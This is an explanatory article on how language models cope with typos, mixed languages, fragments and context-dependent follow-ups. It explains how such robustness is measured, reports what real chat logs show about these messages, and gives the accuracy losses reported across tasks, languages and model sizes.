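# How language models handle messy user input: typos, mixed languages, fragments and follow-ups without context

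## What counts as messy input, and how is its cost measured?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt, the text a person sends it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many coding assistants and customer-service systems. Researchers usually judge a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a rule for marking the replies. Most benchmarks consist of clean prompts, which are complete, correctly spelled requests in a single language. Messy input is ordinary user text with typos, non-standard grammar, mixed languages, or missing information or context, written without intent to deceive the model.

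Suppose a person wants to know how long leftover rice stays safe. The request might arrive in any of these forms:

- Clean: "How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge before it becomes unsafe to eat?"
- With typos: "How logn can I keep cookd rice in the frigde before it becomes unsfe to eat?"
- In two languages: "How long can I keep arroz cocido en la nevera before it becomes unsafe to eat?"
- As a fragment: "rice in fridge how long"
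- As a follow-up, some turns after a message about cooked rice: "and how long in the fridge?"

### Surface noise and missing information

A perfect reader, fluent in English and Spanish and used to bad typing, would give the same answer to the clean, misspelled and half-Spanish versions. Typos and mixed languages are surface noise here, because they change how the message looks but not the information in it. The fragment leaves out whether the rice is cooked, which matters because dry rice keeps for months and cooked rice for a few days. Most readers would guess cooked, since few people refrigerate dry rice. They would usually be right, but better reading cannot make the guess certain. The follow-up is close to meaningless without the earlier message, but easy for anyone who has seen it.

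*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, counts a change as surface noise only if it doesn't alter the correct answer or remove information that the question needs. This depends on the effect of an error, whatever its kind. Typing "frigde" for "fridge" is harmless because readers can tell which word was meant, but a similar slip in a dose or a date can destroy information the question needs. Surface noise and missing information also tend to occur together. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) notes that casual writing often leaves out subjects and context, so a program that rewrites it formally has to invent content as well as tidy the style.

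Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested how much the distinction matters. They damaged programming tasks in several ways and left the automatic tests for the finished programs unchanged. One task asks for a function that sorts a matrix in ascending order by the sums of its rows. In one version they misspelled "ascending", in another they used vaguer words ("arrange" for "sort"), and in another they deleted the requirement for ascending order. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, deleting one such constraint lowered the ten models' accuracy by between 7.9 and 15.3 percentage points. Typos and formatting errors lowered it by at most 3.7 points, and two models did slightly better with them. The comparison is uneven, since one typo is a small change and one deleted constraint may be half the task. But the large loss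 affected strong and weak models alike, which fits Akli and colleagues' explanation that without the constraint, several different programs fit the request and most of them fail the tests.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the same deletions lowered no model's score by more than 4 points. Those problems include sample inputs and outputs, so the prompt often still contains enough information for a model to work out the missing rule.

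A program that sorts the matrix in descending order meets every requirement in the shortened request but still fails the tests, because they check for what the original writer wanted. Unlike the loss from surface noise, part of the loss from missing information is therefore unavoidable unless the model guesses well or asks for clarification.

### How the text reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually words or parts of words. Common words are often a single token. "Development" is one token in the examples of *From Tokens to Words* (2024), but without the "p" it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment", and with a stray "f" in the middle it becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". This is called token splitting, and it gives the model more and rarer pieces than the correct spelling would.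 Correctly spelled words can split too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) shows "Ostriches" split into four tokens. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that favour whole words tend to be more vulnerable to a single wrong letter than those that use smaller units throughout.

Missing information doesn't show up in the tokens this way. "Rice in fridge how long" uses ordinary, correctly spelled words, and none of their tokens indicate that a word is absent. Akli and colleagues had this problem when they trained a small classifier to detect damaged task descriptions. It separated typos and vague wording fairly well, but its most common mistake was to confuse descriptions that lacked a constraint with intact ones.

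### Typo generators, natural errors and attacks

To measure how much typos hurt a model's performance, researchers usually run the questions from an existing benchmark through a typo generator, a program that inserts errors at a chosen rate. A simple one, in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), can drop a letter, swap two letters or hit a neighbouring key, turning "legal" into "lgal", "elgal" or "lehal".

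*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more careful generator called MulTypo. The experimenter sets a typo rate relative to the number of words, so a rate of 0.1 puts four errors into a 40-word question. The probability of picking a word is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. The program then chooses a position, favouring later letters, and replaces, inserts, deletes or transposes a character. It takes replacements from neighbouring keys on the language's keyboard, and it transposes two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It leaves numbers, whether in digits or words, and the task instructions around the question unchanged. These exemptions make the errors a little less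 realistic, but they help keep the typos from changing the meaning of the task.

Human judges accepted on average 10 of 15 English sentences from MulTypo as natural, compared with fewer than 5 from a generator that ignored keyboard layout. They may have rejected the other third of MulTypo's sentences because some had an error rate of 0.7. MulTypo also models only physical keyboards, so it misses errors introduced by phone typing and autocorrect. The experimenter chooses the error rate. In real text messages, roughly a quarter of the words depart from standard spelling, according to a count cited in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026).

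Concern about synthetic errors predates chatbots. Before about 2010, research on misspellings went mostly into correction tools, according to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025). *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) helped revive interest. It found that real human misspellings cut a French translation system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 42.5 to 17.4.

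Some altered text falls outside ordinary mess because its writer wants the program to fail. Spammers misspell words to slip past filters, and security researchers search for the smallest edit that changes a model's output. A deliberate misspelling still counts as ordinary mess if the writer isn't trying to deceive, as with the stretched-out "wow" that Sperduti and Moreo class as deliberate but that is only meant for emphasis. The distinction matters when reading results, because tests with random typos estimate the average harm a careless typist should expect, while attacks look for the worst case. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), random typos and mixed noise lowered the accuracy of one system, Jev, by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 points, while a few typos placed by an attack were enough to flip confident decisions.

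### Drop, relative drop and flip rate

Suppose a model answers the same 100 benchmark questions twice, once in clean form and once with typos. It gets 90 right in clean form and 84 with typos.

| | Right when messy | Wrong when messy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong when clean | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The drop is the clean score minus the messy score, in percentage points. A model that scores 90% on clean input and 84% on messy input has a drop of 6 points. The relative drop is the drop divided by the clean score, in this case 6 / 90, or 6.7%. A model that fell from 30% to 24% would also have a drop of 6 points, but its relative drop would be 20%.

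The choice between these measures can change the outcome of a comparison. Zhao and colleagues report that at a typo rate of 0.1 the smallest instruction-tuned model in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, which makes the large model look far sturdier. Converted to points, the losses are about 2.4 and 2.3. Points show how many more answers will fail, while the percentage shows how much of its ability a model keeps. Neither measure works well for very weak models, since a model that is already guessing has little left to lose. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) leaves models with an accuracy of 30% or less on clean input out of its main discussion of typos for roughly this reason.

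Both measures hide how many answers changed. In the table, ten answers turned from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so correctness changed on 14 questions although the score fell by only 6 points. The flip rate is meant to capture this. It is the share of items whose answer changes between the clean and the messy version, but papers differ on what counts as a change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a study of compressed models, counts only changes between right and wrong, which would give 14% here. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), which reorders the options of multiple-choice questions, counts any change in the chosen option. By that rule the flip rate could be anywhere from 14% to 20%, depending on how many of the six questions that were wrong both times got a different wrong answer. Under either definition, the flip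 rate is at least as large as the drop in score, and it does not penalise a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

A typo can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and an explanation that Dutta and colleagues give for model compression probably applies here too. Answers tend to change when the model gives its two leading options nearly equal probability, since a small disturbance can then tip the choice in either direction. Wrong answers are more often this close than right ones. Ok and colleagues also find that changes are concentrated in close cases when they reorder the options.

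Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out almost completely in the average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions, a cruder disturbance than a typo. GPT-5.5's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by 0.3 points. Its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points, even after a correction for chance variation.

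### Matched prompts and the noise floor

These comparisons assume matched prompts, which are versions of one task that differ only in how the request is written. Without matching, a low score on messy prompts might only mean that those tasks were harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the problem to two students who sit exams from different years, where the one with the better mark may have had the easier paper. Matching also makes small effects easier to detect. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that an unmatched comparison needs a gap of about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies when one model answers two versions of each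 question.

With matched prompts, McNemar's exact test can check whether a drop could be due to chance. It ignores the questions on which both versions agree and treats the rest as coin tosses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a similar small example. In the table, 14 questions changed, and they split 10 to 4. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so 100 questions are too few to establish this 6-point drop. With the same proportions in 1,000 questions, the split would be 100 to 40, and a fair coin would almost never give one that uneven.

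Measurements also need to correct for the model's own inconsistency, because many models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. When Ok and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the same multiple-choice questions twice, 16.8% of its answers changed, compared with 21.0% when they reordered the options. For two other recent OpenAI models, repeating and reordering changed answers about equally often. A researcher who ran each version only once would have attributed all of the changes to the reordering.

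In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt twice unchanged to measure how much replies vary without any edits. They counted a reply as changed only if both its content and its quality differed, and a score of 100 means none did. Across eleven models, identical prompts averaged 94.3, while prompts with edits such as altered spelling, punctuation or tone averaged 85.5. So about 6 of the 14.5 points lost on edited prompts were not caused by the edits.

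Running the clean version of the 100 questions in the table a second time gives an estimate of how often correctness changes without typos. If it changed on 5 questions between the two clean runs, typos would account for only about 9 of the 14 changes. Random changes affect the drop less than the flip rate, because those in opposite directions tend to cancel in a score but all count toward the flip rate.

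## What do real messages look like, and how is that measured?

An experimenter needs to know how often real users make typos in order to set a typo generator to a realistic rate, and how often they send fragments, follow-ups or mixed-language messages in order to include the right share of each in a test. These proportions, together called a system's traffic shape, differ so much between systems that borrowing another system's figures is risky. The best source is the system's own logs, which record what users typed and what the model replied. Researchers at Amazon found that people write less carefully to bots than to human staff, so chats with staff are a poor substitute.

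### Choosing which messages to count

Chat logs can include button taps as well as typed messages, and counting the taps lowers the measured rate of spelling errors. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose chatbot of the same name that the researchers ran on WhatsApp for 15 months. Its first 96 users typed 5,671 queries and tapped buttons or ready-made questions 9,866 times. Eltigani and colleagues found spelling errors in 9% of the typed queries they checked. Because taps contain no typing errors, including them would lower that rate to about 3%.

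Test traffic can distort the figures too. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,726 conversations with chatbots that college teachers had set up. In 741 of them, the teachers were testing their own bots, and they wrote shorter messages than the intended users did. Coding logs also contain text that software inserts on the user's side of the conversation. For *SWE-chat*, a collection of logged coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) had to remove interruption notices and other automatic messages before sorting the prompts by topic.

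The operator then has to choose between sampling messages and sampling users. In WaLLM's first three months, 6% of users sent 80% of the queries. Suppose a chatbot has the same imbalance, with 6 of its 100 users sending 800 of its 1,000 messages. Those six misspell something in 5% of their messages, while the other 94 users misspell something in 25% of theirs. A random sample of messages would show errors in about 9% (40 + 50 of the 1,000), but the average user makes an error in about 24% of their messages.

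The first figure is right for estimating the model's workload, and the second for estimating how many people will run into trouble. An operator needs both, so it makes sense to draw one random sample from all messages and another by picking users at random and taking a few messages from each. The samples should include the turns before each message, because without them nobody can judge whether "and how long in the fridge?" was clear.

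### What to record about each message

Length is the easiest property to measure. The median is more useful than the mean because a few users paste in whole documents. The intended users in *EduWild* wrote a median of nine words per message, so the clean 16-word question about cooked rice would be longer than a typical message.

Tokens per word is the number of tokens the model's own tokenizer produces for a message, divided by the number of words. If nine words in a ten-word message are single tokens and the tenth is misspelled and splits into four, the ratio is 1.3. This measure needs no dictionary, and it reflects how a misspelling changes the input the model receives. But names, code and many languages other than English also split into many tokens, so a message with a high ratio is worth checking but may not contain typos.

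Measuring language mixing requires a label for every word, because one label for the whole message hides it. A language detector would probably classify "How long can I keep arroz cocido en la nevera before it becomes unsafe to eat?" as English, although 5 of its 16 words are Spanish. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts language switches in text that models write in Chinese and English, and its rule also works for user messages. A switch occurs wherever a word is in a different language from the text before it, ignoring formulas and code. The rice question has two switches, at "arroz" and at "before". Spanish and English are harder to separate than Chinese and English, because they share an alphabet and words such as "no" and "final". Researchers often condense the labels into a code-mixing index, a single number for how mixed a text is.

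Missing information takes more preparation to label, since the labeller has to know what should have been there. For each common type of request, the operator lists the fields the task requires, such as the restaurant, date, time and number of people for a table booking. The labeller then marks each field as stated, recoverable from earlier turns, or absent. Gaps can be very common. The RealSWE study classifies 88% of coding requests as sparse.

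For dependence on earlier turns, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, sort every message after the first into one of three groups:

- A new ask makes sense alone, such as "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?"
- A follow-up with feedback gives a concrete instruction about an earlier answer, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example."
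- A follow-up without feedback refers back and gives no such instruction, such as "And does George like it too?"

Corrections and rephrasings should have their own label, because they can show that the model misread an earlier message. Baumann and colleagues distinguish between users who add missing context or change direction, those who reject the work, and those who report that it is broken.

### Why spelling checkers miscount

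A spelling checker flags words that aren't in its dictionary. In the message "Can Nguyen's getUserId patch fix the bug mañana?", a basic English checker would probably flag three of the eight words (a surname, a function name and a Spanish word), though none is misspelled. It would miss the error in "flight form Boston", where the writer meant "from". It would also pass "Why my gums start aching", part of a query to WaLLM, because only the grammar is non-standard.

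False typo detections are most frequent where names, code and mixed languages are common. A raw count would therefore make programmers and bilingual users appear to make the most typos.

Automatic spell-checking works better if the researcher first removes code blocks, web addresses and file names, detects personal names, and labels the language of each word so that it can be looked up in the right dictionary. The tools for these steps also make mistakes. Baumann and colleagues ran a language detector over their coding prompts and checked 2,000 of its labels by hand, choosing those that were low-confidence or named a very rare language. Most of these prompts were English instructions mixed with code. Someone therefore has to check a sample of flagged words to see how many are real errors, and a sample of unflagged messages to see how many errors the checker missed. A small study can instead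 annotate its messages by hand, as Eltigani and colleagues did with 360 queries.

### How large the sample must be

Suppose a labeller finds spelling errors in 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages, a rate of 5%. The standard error of a proportion p in n independent messages is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 3.6% and 6.4%.

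The formula assumes that messages are independent, but messages from the same person aren't, since a careless typist makes errors in many of them. When every user contributes the same number of messages, m, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one user's messages are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' messages) to 1 (all the same). If the 1,000 messages came from 100 users with ten each, and ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8 and the interval would widen to 2.3 points either way. If ρ were 1, so that each user made errors either always or never, the 1,000 messages would give only as much information as 100 messages from different users, and the interval would be 4.3 points either way.

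Roughly 290 of WaLLM's 360 queries came from about half a dozen people, so a single heavy user with an unfamiliar keyboard could shift its 9% spelling-error rate. The margin of error would be about 3 points either way if the queries were independent. To account for the uneven contributions, a researcher can repeatedly resample whole users instead of single messages and see how much the rate varies.

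Messages also cluster by product and project. Five of the 35 chatbots that Liu and colleagues analysed account for 56% of the conversations with intended users, so the later analyses give every chatbot equal weight. In *SWE-chat*, 16% of sessions come from one code repository, which belongs to the company whose tool records the sessions.

### Checking the labels

Large studies have too many messages for people to read, so most use a language model to label them. To check the model, two people label the same sample independently and settle their disagreements, and the researcher compares the model's labels with the labels they agreed on. Raw agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. If 5% of messages contain typos, a labeller that marks every message as clean is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c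 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. The labeller that marks every message as clean gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gets 1.

Liu and colleagues followed this procedure with 45 conversations and 29 types of chatbot failure. The two human labellers reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other, and the model reached 0.85 against the labels they settled on. The 0.85 may be slightly high, because the labellers also used the 45 conversations to refine the definitions in the model's instructions.

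Automatic labels can be much less reliable than human ones, even when people agree with each other. For *SWE-chat*, two people judged whether a prompt pushed back against the coding agent and agreed on 85 of 90 cases, a kappa of 0.89. The model that labelled the full collection was right on 79 of 100. Baumann and colleagues also tested a model that got 83 right, but it cost far more to run over whole transcripts.

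### Protecting privacy

People paste passwords, medical details and other people's names into chats. Baumann and colleagues include only public projects whose developers opted in to recording. They run one program over every message to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove passwords and access keys.

Redaction changes the text that researchers want to measure. A placeholder differs in length and token count from the name it replaces, and a program that looks for names may miss a misspelled one. An operator can avoid some of these problems by computing lengths, error counts and language labels on the original text under restricted access, and releasing only the results.

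Without user identities, nobody can tell which conversations came from the same person or widen the intervals to account for it. This is the case in *EduWild*, whose course chatbots had no user accounts. Replacing each user's name with a random code would make both possible. Conversations can still identify people indirectly, and Liu and colleagues plan to share theirs only with researchers who agree not to try to identify anyone.

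### What published logs show

WaLLM's users were English-speaking adults from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States. Eltigani and colleagues found that 9% of typed queries had spelling errors, 11% were lists of keywords and 2% were in another language. They also found that 22% needed context from outside the message, as in "what would be a good multivitamin in my case?" The previous query and answer supplied that context for 63% of these, but nothing earlier in the conversation supplied it for 36%. Queries whose context was missing from the conversation therefore made up about 8% of all typed queries, nearly as many as had spelling errors.

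WaLLM's figure of 2% of messages is a poor guide to code-switching, because the study recruited English speakers, and those who wrote in Arabic or Urdu first asked whether it would understand. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a small study of people using four languages, 28% of one group of 18 changed language at least once while chatting about university, and 67% did when the topic was culture. These are shares of people in an experiment, not of messages, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2%. Neither study estimates how common code-switching is in the ordinary traffic of a multilingual service.

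Follow-ups are common in longer conversations. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 label the later messages in 350 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. It classed 36.4% as new asks, 30.5% as follow-ups with feedback and 33.1% as follow-ups without, so nearly two thirds depended on something earlier. But the sample contained only conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges, and many conversations are shorter. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sampled WildChat's English conversations and found that 63% had only one user message. WildChat began as about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access in return for letting researchers publish them. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected conversations along with the users' own reports of failure, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up prompt.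 The share was 80% for coding and 31% for brainstorming.

Estimates of how often users retry or revise a request differ about tenfold between *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which uses WildChat, and *ThoughtTrace* (2026):

| Type of user message | *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | *ThoughtTrace* |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| New request | 40.4% | 12.5% |
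| Retry or revision | 31.3% | 2.9% |
| Variation on the earlier task | no such label | 2.3% |
| Extension of the earlier task | no such label | 57.0% |
| Positive feedback | 1.3% | no such label |

First requests make up about a quarter of messages in both, so conversations in both average about four user messages, and length can't explain the gap. The labels probably explain much of it. A reply like "make it shorter" has to be labeled a new request or a retry in the first scheme, while in the second it can also be labeled an extension. The users differ too. An operator comparing their own rate with a published one should use exactly the same definitions.

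Users often disagree openly with coding agents. As of September 2026, *SWE-chat* holds almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 589 open-source developers. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in about 46% of turns, and either pushed back or interrupted in 50.2%. In the first release, which had 6,000 sessions, the combined share was 44%.

The 46% is uncertain because 21% of the automatic labels were wrong. If all the wrong labels were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, it would be about 67%. If the model erred equally often on prompts with and without pushback, the true rate would be about 43%. Users also push back for reasons other than messy input, such as when the agent makes a plain mistake or they change their minds. Still, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so some of the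 corrections probably contain information it could have obtained earlier by asking. The data leave out developers who abandon an agent's work entirely, because the recording tool saves a session only when the developer keeps some of the output.

### Failures that users do not report

Counting user corrections misses the failures that users don't complain about. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures and gave one in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed. In one common pattern, the model gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant.

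The 79% is partly a result of how short the conversations are. A person who sends only one message has no chance to complain about the answer. In conversations with several user messages, 50% of failures showed no sign of trouble.

The labels also have not been checked against human judgments. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same short report, which listed tags that three models had already assigned to each conversation for signals such as user frustration. When the two models judged the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. The higher agreement is therefore mostly evidence that the models interpret a list of tags in the same way.

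People's judgements of replies also suggest that many failures draw no complaint in the conversation. Eltigani and colleagues rated 9% of WaLLM's replies as unacceptable, and users let nearly two thirds of those pass without correcting the bot, rephrasing or requesting another answer. That is only about 20 replies. *MonitrLLM* asked users themselves, who reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-ups and 12% of those without. Combining these rates puts about a fifth of the reported failures in conversations with a single prompt, where the log would contain no complaint.

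Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models fail less, by having four of them answer the prompts from 2,000 conversations that each had a single user message. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Problems related to missing information fell less. The labelling models marked 39.5% of the original answers as going ahead without clarifying the request, compared with 21.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers with silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, and drifting off topic fell from 3.7% to zero.

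### How traffic changes between periods and groups

Measurements of traffic can go out of date, and they may not carry over to new users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied both problems in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. They divided the first messages of English WildChat conversations by time, user and location. The time division has 12 equal-sized "months". The eight user groups are based on when a person first appeared and how much they wrote. The nine locations include California, Moscow and Tokyo. Each of the 192 settings combines training prompts from one period, user group or place with test prompts from another. Of these, 64 are for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places.

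The researchers used a score called MAUVE to measure how far apart two sets of prompts are. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar prompts get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. Two histograms, P and Q, show the share of each set that falls into each cluster.

MAUVE then forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P and of Q from R, which is large when a histogram has many prompts in clusters where the mixture has few. It converts each divergence d to e^(−kd), where k is a fixed constant, so a divergence of 0 becomes 1 and a large one comes close to 0. The score is the area under the curve formed by plotting the two converted values against each other for every λ. Identical histograms score 1, and sets with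 no clusters in common score close to 0.

Seegmiller and Preum also tested what a mismatch does to a model. In each setting they trained two copies of the same small model, one on the mismatched prompts and one on prompts from the same period or group as the test. GPT-4o then compared their answers to 100 test prompts. The results, averaged over three base models, were:

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
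|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other, so all three kinds of difference are well beyond chance. The score for places may exaggerate how much English prompts vary, because the language filter let through some prompts in other languages, such as the French "explique de manière claire pour ma documentation ma pipeline" from Paris.

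On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons against a model with matching training data. This doesn't mean its accuracy fell by 73%, because a model can lose most comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse. For time, the results were fairly even, with 44% losses and 37% wins.

MAUVE did not predict the losses well across the three kinds of difference. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods, yet the mismatched model lost about twice as often in the user-group comparison, possibly because both models in the time settings trained on the early months and the matched model only added later ones. Heavy users also sent many near-copies of the same template, so a model trained on their prompts may have already trained on requests almost identical to those in the test.

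LENS can't separate the effect of messy writing from the effects of other differences between prompts. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, and that prompts from different places differed in cultural references as well as in their English. Because the prompts aren't matched, there is no way to tell how much of the loss comes from style and how much from topic.

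An operator can still use the distance measure to check whether traffic has changed by more than chance. The check compares the distance between this quarter's messages and last quarter's with the distance between two random halves of the same quarter. If the traffic has changed, the operator should measure the proportions again before using them to weight test scores.

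## How much accuracy do typos and non-native grammar cost?

With about one typo in every ten words, language models lose one to four percentage points of accuracy on average. Rewriting questions to imitate a beginner's English has lowered accuracy on a maths test by as much as 27 points, but many such rewrites also changed or dropped part of the question.

### How MulTypo places its typos

Zhao and colleagues measured how much typos reduce accuracy using MulTypo, their typo generator, which picks longer words more often and skips numbers. It inserts typos one at a time and, after each one, halves that word's chance of being picked again, which spreads the typos over the text.

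Within the chosen word, the first letter has a weight of zero because people rarely mistype it. The second letter has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights between them rise in equal steps. In "fridge", the typo has a 27% chance of falling on the final "e" and a 13% chance of falling on the "r".

The program then inserts a letter 15.25% of the time and replaces, deletes or transposes letters 28.25% of the time each. Insertions are rarer because research on typing found them to be less common. The program replaces a letter with the one directly to its left or right on the keyboard, so "fridge" can become "fridhe". It transposes two letters only if different hands type them, so "fridge" can become "firdge" but not "frigde", because the left hand types both "d" and "g".

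In 11 of 12 languages, human judges found MulTypo's typos more natural than those of a generator that ignored keyboard layout. The exception was Arabic, where they accepted 6.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo and 6.6 from the other generator. More than half of the judges for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian reported only a basic command of the language.

### Losses by task and typo rate

Zhao and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested a base version of each model and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, for a total of 18 versions.

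In one of the maths problems, a girl places a quarter of the pieces of a 1,000-piece jigsaw, and her mother places a third of the rest. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters answered the clean question correctly in English, German and Russian, saying that 500 pieces remained. When the question contained typos such as "piecrs" for "pieces", the model got it wrong in all three languages.

The next table gives scores for the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions in English, German, French and Hindi. The last three columns use real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history instead of MulTypo's.

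| Task | MulTypo 0.1 | MulTypo 0.4 | MulTypo 0.7 | Wikipedia 0.1 | Wikipedia 0.4 | Wikipedia 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 56 | 49 | 43 | 58 | 50 | 39 |
| Reading comprehension | 77 | 65 | 62 | 73 | 64 | 53 |
| Knowledge exam | 43 | 38 | 31 | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| School maths | 54 | 43 | 39 | 53 | 36 | 16 |
| Translation | 35 | 31 | 30 | 35 | 28 | 22 |

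Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do the most harm in reasoning tasks and little in sentence inference (the first row). The results at a typo rate of 0.1 support this well. The Qwen models barely changed on inference, while their reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50 to about 45. At high rates, the contrast depends on whether guessing is taken into account. Gemma's inference score fell from 56 to 43, but guessing gets a third of those questions right, so Gemma lost more than half of its lead over guessing. Its maths score fell from 54 to 39, a drop of a little over a quarter.

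The Wikipedia columns suggest that MulTypo is a reasonable substitute for real misspellings at low error rates but may be too mild at high ones. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, the model scored higher with MulTypo's errors than with either Wikipedia's or those from the generator that ignored the keyboard. The gap is widest in maths at a rate of 0.7, where the model scored 39 with MulTypo and 16 with real errors. Some of that gap probably comes from lost information, because the Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

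The maths scores also depend on a 200-token limit per answer. If typos make a model write longer explanations, it may reach the limit before it gives the result.

### Losses by language

At a typo rate of 0.1, the relative drop varied widely between languages:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
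| Greek | 0.2% gain | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues infer that models cope best in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. German, French and Hindi fit this pattern well. English fits it less well than the paper suggests, since Qwen lost more of its score in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Some tasks also don't include every language, so part of the difference between languages may come from the tasks.

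Typos in the source text did less harm to translations from English than to translations into English. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern on 60 competition maths problems in five languages, where heavy typos hurt most in Russian and Bengali.

### Model size, instruction tuning and examples

Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. In the OLMo family, the relative drop at a typo rate of 0.1 shrank from 9.5% for the smallest instruction-tuned model to 7.9% and then 4.3% for the largest. Gemma's drops also shrank with size, but Qwen's were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. In percentage points, all nine losses were between about 1.7 and 4, and they didn't shrink steadily with size in any family. In this test, larger models gave more right answers with or without typos, but lost about as many to typos as small models did.

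Instruction tuning raised scores on clean questions but did not make the models more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 0.4, the tuned Gemma models' maths scores fell from about 48 to 33, and in many cases tuned models lost at least as many points as the base versions. This is weak evidence that tuning makes models less robust, because a model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose. Similarly, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models but left the gap between clean and misspelled questions almost unchanged.

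### Typos combined with non-native grammar

Someone who is still learning English may make grammatical mistakes and typos in the same message. Liu, Yang and colleagues at Harvard tested these errors separately and together in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), using four versions of every question: clean, with altered grammar, with typos from MulTypo, and with both.

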